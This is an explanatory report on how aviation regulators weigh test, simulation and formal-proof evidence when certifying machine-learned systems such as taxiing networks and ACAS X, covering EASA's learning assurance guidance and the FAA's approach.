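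## How aviation regulators weigh the evidence

Aviation regulators set a numerical limit for the worst failures, which most road-vehicle rules lack. On a large airliner, a fault that would prevent a safe landing may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. The figure comes from accident history. When regulators chose it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed 100 possible catastrophic faults per aircraft and shared that tenth among them:

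1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour.

### The billion-hour argument

Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that testing alone could not establish such a rate for software.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered whether redundancy could reduce the testing needed. If two separately written programs each fail once in 32,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A tester would then need only about 96,000 hours without failure for each program. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, so the two programs may fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. To rule that out, the tester would have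 to run the pair together for billions of hours.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a clean record says about the future. Suppose that every failure rate seems equally plausible before testing. After T hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

T/(T + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and a tester would need a billion failure-free hours to show the same chance for the next billion. A tester who starts out more confident needs fewer hours, but most of the final confidence then comes from what the tester believed before testing.

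Simulation can supply the hours. Ten thousand processors, each simulating flight at 100 times real speed, would complete three billion hours in 125 days. But the result holds for real aircraft only if the simulator includes every cause of failure that occurs more than about once in a billion hours, and more simulation cannot show that it does.

### Development assurance and DO-333

Regulators therefore rely on development assurance, which means checking how developers specified, wrote and tested the software, rather than asking them to demonstrate a failure rate. The more harm a failure could do, the more checks they require. The table also lists the test hours that the 3/n rule would require at each level.

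| Worst effect of a failure | Assurance level | Limit per flight hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion (342,000 years) |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 (4 months) |

The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. Developers must trace code to written requirements and test each requirement. At level A, they must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "if the other aircraft is close and descending, climb", the tests must include one case where only the distance changes the outcome and another where only the descent does.

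Neural networks do not fit this scheme. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements, and that a single test case can achieve 100% structural coverage.

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and the developer must justify every assumption. Some tests on the aircraft's own computer remain necessary, because a proof about a program does not cover the hardware that runs it. DO-333 assumes that the developer has written down what the software should do, but developers specify much of a neural network's behaviour only through examples.

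### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an alternative for machine learning in Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024. The paper is not binding, but applicants can use it to see what EASA is likely to expect. Its central idea is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the data and the training process.

Take the network that steers a Cessna along a taxiway from camera images. Learning assurance would involve roughly these steps:

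1. **Operational domain.** The applicant lists the conditions in which the system will work, such as times of day and types of weather, with a range for each. For the network itself, the list also includes properties of the camera image, such as brightness and blur from vibration.
2. **Data requirements.** The applicant specifies how accurate, complete and representative the images must be, and divides them into three separate sets. The first trains the network, the second helps to choose between versions, and the third tests the result.
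3. **Generalisation.** The applicant gives a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new images than on those used in development.
4. **Verification of the trained model.** The applicant measures performance on the test set, then checks the network's response to small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and to adverse conditions, such as fog.
5. **Verification of the deployed model.** The applicant converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer, checks that its properties have survived, and tests it again with the real sensors connected.

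The first step is harder than it looks. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts can often state the range of each condition but can hardly specify in advance how conditions such as weather and visibility depend on one another. They propose building the domain from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition supports similar conditions, with a strength aᵢ between 0 and 1 that falls with distance, and the combined support for a new condition is

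1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a_N).

Two records with strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 give a combined support of 0.7. The condition counts as inside the domain if its combined support exceeds a threshold. This rule makes the boundary reproducible, but a domain built from recordings may exclude a safe condition, or one the aircraft will meet, only because nobody recorded anything like it.

EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the data points in each. It also asks applicants to evaluate performance with a "coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". As in combinatorial testing, covering pairs could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once.

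Simulated images have a limited role in these tests because EASA prefers data from real operations, supplemented by synthetic data where appropriate, for example at the edge of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for surrogate models, networks that imitate an existing calculation. Their test data may come entirely from an accurate model. The ACAS Xu networks seem to qualify because they imitate a lookup table that can supply the right answer for any test.

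### Where tests and proofs appear

EASA divides its guidance into numbered objectives and suggests how applicants might meet each one. Its wording on tests and formal methods matters most in the objectives below.

| Objective | What the applicant verifies | Tests | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-10 | The trained model meets its requirements | "recommended" | Not mentioned |
| LM-13 | The trained model is robust in adverse conditions | Test cases "should" support the work | "promising" |
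| IMP-06 | Conversion has not damaged the model's properties | Not mentioned | Given as an example of methods "expected to be necessary" |
| IMP-11 | The deployed model meets its requirements once integrated | "necessary" | Not mentioned |

This guidance does not legally require tests or proofs. Tests have the stronger position because EASA considers them necessary for the integrated system and names no alternative there. The wording of IMP-06 comes close to requiring formal methods but gives them only as an example, and in its introduction to that stage EASA also mentions rerunning the same test data and comparing results. A proof is a sensible choice for conversion because it only has to show that two versions of one network agree, which doesn't require a formula for every image of a taxiway.

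EASA notes that formal methods for assessing robustness currently seem limited to "local evaluations", such as checking the effect of small changes to one image. It suggests using them to find inputs that mislead the network, much as the taxiing study did with Marabou, and then retraining on those inputs. EASA also warns that returning to training in response to test results may invalidate the test set, so the applicant may need a new one.

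### Two partnerships, two kinds of guarantee

EASA explored formal methods with the avionics company Collins Aerospace in a project called ForMuLA. EASA reports that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. In the table above, robustness corresponds most closely to LM-13, and compliance with intended behaviour to LM-10.

The study's example was a convolutional network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. A verifier can check, for instance, that small errors in the sensor readings never change the estimate by more than a stated amount. The network helps plan maintenance and does not control anything, so the study did not address what happens when a controller's output changes its next input. The report also keeps its discussion generic and recommends no particular tools.

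EASA's two CoDANN projects relied more on statistics. Its partner in both was Daedalean, a company that developed camera-based landing guidance. EASA published the first report in March 2020, and the second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021. A central question was whether developers can guarantee a network's performance on images it has never seen.

One possible guarantee is a generalisation bound, which limits the gap between a network's error rate in training and its error rate in operation. In the version that EASA gives in the concept paper, the gap is less than

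√[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ))/N],

where N is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the family of models is, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With d at one million, ten million examples limit the gap to 55 percentage points, which is useless. Reducing it to one point would take about 124 billion examples. The first CoDANN report concluded that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

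A separate test set gives a much tighter bound, because the bound doesn't depend on the network's size. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,500 independent test images are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The test images have to come from the same distribution as the images in operation, just as random cut-ins have to match real traffic.

Even then, the bound is on errors per image, not failures per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 1% error rate means 360 errors an hour. Suppose the landing system fails only after five wrong images in a row. If the errors were independent, it would fail about once in 280,000 hours, which meets the limit for level C. But low sun that spoils one image will probably spoil the next four. The calculation relies on the same kind of independence assumption that Butler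 and Finelli rejected for redundant programs.

A formal proof covers every input in a small region but may not apply to the images the aircraft encounters. Although a statistical bound covers the whole distribution of images, it allows some errors, which may all occur in the same weather.

### Which learned systems are covered

EASA sorts applications by how much authority the software has. At Level 1, it assists a person, who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions while a person supervises and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, with at most remote supervision.

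Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2 and concentrates on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. It also includes some first objectives for unsupervised learning. EASA will initially accept supervised learning only at assurance levels C and D, and unsupervised learning only at level D. It excludes networks that keep learning in operation.

Issue 02 does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. Many of the controllers discussed in this field learn this way. Their training data depend on their own actions, so there is no fixed set of labelled images to check for completeness. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, and invited comments until 12 August. In a paper for a conference that September, EASA (2026) still listed reinforcement learning among emerging technologies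 for discussion.

Researchers have tried simulation-based qualification. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes software that learned to recommend turns and altitude changes in a simulation of London's airspace built with data from more than 20 million flights. The software completed an assessment that involved human participants and used a framework adapted from the British air traffic service NATS. The assessment was part of a research programme, so it is evidence that assessors can examine such a system in simulation, but not that a regulator has approved one.

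### From guidance to binding rules

In November 2025, EASA began turning its guidance into rules with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it says responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 with supervised and unsupervised learning, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. The group that helped develop the proposal included the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

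During the consultation, the pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA argued in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) that AI must support pilots, not replace them, and that humans must keep full control. Keeping a pilot in charge can reduce the harm caused by a network's failure, and therefore the amount of evidence required for the network. But this works only if the pilot notices the error in time, and tests of the network alone cannot show whether the pilot will.

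The first proposal contains a general framework. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. This is a large task, as EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend. EASA's September paper does not include the second proposal in its list of the agency's recent work.

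EASA can approve individual systems before the rules are complete by agreeing on special conditions with each applicant. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway overrun warnings as a likely first use, followed by the detection of other aircraft. Both systems would inform pilots but not control the aircraft.

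### The American approach and a shared standard

The FAA began with individual applications instead of a general framework. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case in which Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network replaces a calculation that needs much more computing power. It falls under level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins documented the operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results on accuracy and reliability. The FAA then recorded the agreed means of compliance in an issue paper, a document it uses for novel questions in a particular project.

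American and European companies have also been working on a common standard, ED-324/ARP6983, through the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. The companies planned to publish a first version in mid-2026 that would cover only levels C and D, and they had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA worried that the standard might come too late for its rulemaking, while the FAA objected that it concentrated on the development process instead of the finished product.

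The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the deployed model's precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence in the output, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data, and then show that the model meets them. This approach gives more weight to how the finished network performs than to how it was trained, so a well-documented training process would not make up for poor results. Random tests give direct evidence of expected error, and a proof could establish a limit on sensitivity. However, expected error is an average and can be small even if the model makes dangerous errors in rare conditions, so applicants would still have to look for those errors.

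Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers, warn that separate American and European requirements could make learned systems too expensive to certify. They have an obvious interest in a single process, but duplicated paperwork would also take up effort that could go into testing.

### Simulated encounters and ACAS X

ACAS X is the best precedent for accepting simulation evidence about a safety-critical decision system. Its developers could not justify every entry in its lookup table by hand, so they relied heavily on encounter models, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory fitted to radar recordings.

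An encounter model is a naturalistic distribution of encounters between aircraft. The tester first samples the altitudes, speeds and climb rates of two aircraft that will pass close to each other, then samples second-by-second changes in their movements. Each encounter is simulated with and without the collision avoidance system. The risk ratio is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A system that prevents nine in ten near-collisions and causes none has a risk ratio of 0.1.

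This method avoids simulating hours in which nothing happens. If an aircraft has such an encounter once in 10,000 flight hours, six million encounters represent 60 billion hours of flight. In the comparison of nearly six million encounters described earlier, ACAS X had about 1,000 near mid-air collisions and the older system, TCAS, had about 1,300. The sampling error on each count is about 3%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

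The encounter model is still an assumption, but it matters less here because both systems faced the same encounters. If real aircraft climb more steeply than the model predicts, both near-collision rates change, though not necessarily by the same proportion. The developers also conducted flight tests, and the adaptive stress tests showed them specific ways the system could fail. In 2018, the standards body RTCA published performance requirements for the airliner version.

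ACAS X is a weaker precedent for a learned controller that flies the aircraft. It advises pilots in the rare cases when air traffic control and other safeguards have failed, and it could be compared with a predecessor that had been in service for decades. Its inputs are a few positions and speeds, which a simulator can reproduce much more faithfully than camera images. An encounter model also does not estimate how often a landing camera will meet glare on a wet runway.

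### Proof, tests or both

The case for requiring proof is strongest at levels A and B, where nobody can test for long enough. Such a requirement is realistic for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, although proofs about their individual decisions did not rule out the near-collisions that Bak and Tran found. A strict requirement would in effect ban networks that use a camera, because nobody can define the possible images mathematically. EASA's initial limit to levels C and D already has much the same effect at levels A and B.

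At those lower levels, tests can provide more of the evidence. A fleet of 100 aircraft flying ten hours a day would collect the 300,000 hours for level C in 300 days. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that EASA's proposed Issue 03 would allow "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to gather data. If the network has no control during these flights, they have the same weakness as replayed recordings, because the next image depends on the pilot's steering, not the network's.

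The same post describes a proposal to lower the required assurance level by one step if a system makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This would help systems that prevent many more accidents than they cause. The safety argument would then depend partly on the estimate of that benefit, so an error in the assumed traffic or weather could lead the regulator to accept too little evidence.

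Combining simulation with formal proof makes most sense where each addresses a different claim. For a network that replaces the ACAS Xu table, a developer could use simulated encounters to show that the table works well. A verifier could then try to prove that the network gives the same advice as the table for every input. Wherever the proof fails, the aircraft could consult the table, so the simulation results for the table would also apply to the network. The developer would still need to test the encounter model, the sensors and the aircraft's response.

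A network that learns directly from images has no table to fall back on. Its developers could place a simpler, proven monitor around it, as with the driving policy. EASA allows no reduction in assurance level for items inside a learned component, so putting the monitor inside that component would not lower the network's level. A separate monitor would also need its own measurements, such as a satellite position, which could show that the aircraft is leaving the taxiway centreline even when the camera image misleads the network. The developer could prove that the monitor stops the aircraft in time if the position is correct to within a metre, then use flight and taxi tests to measure how often the error is larger.
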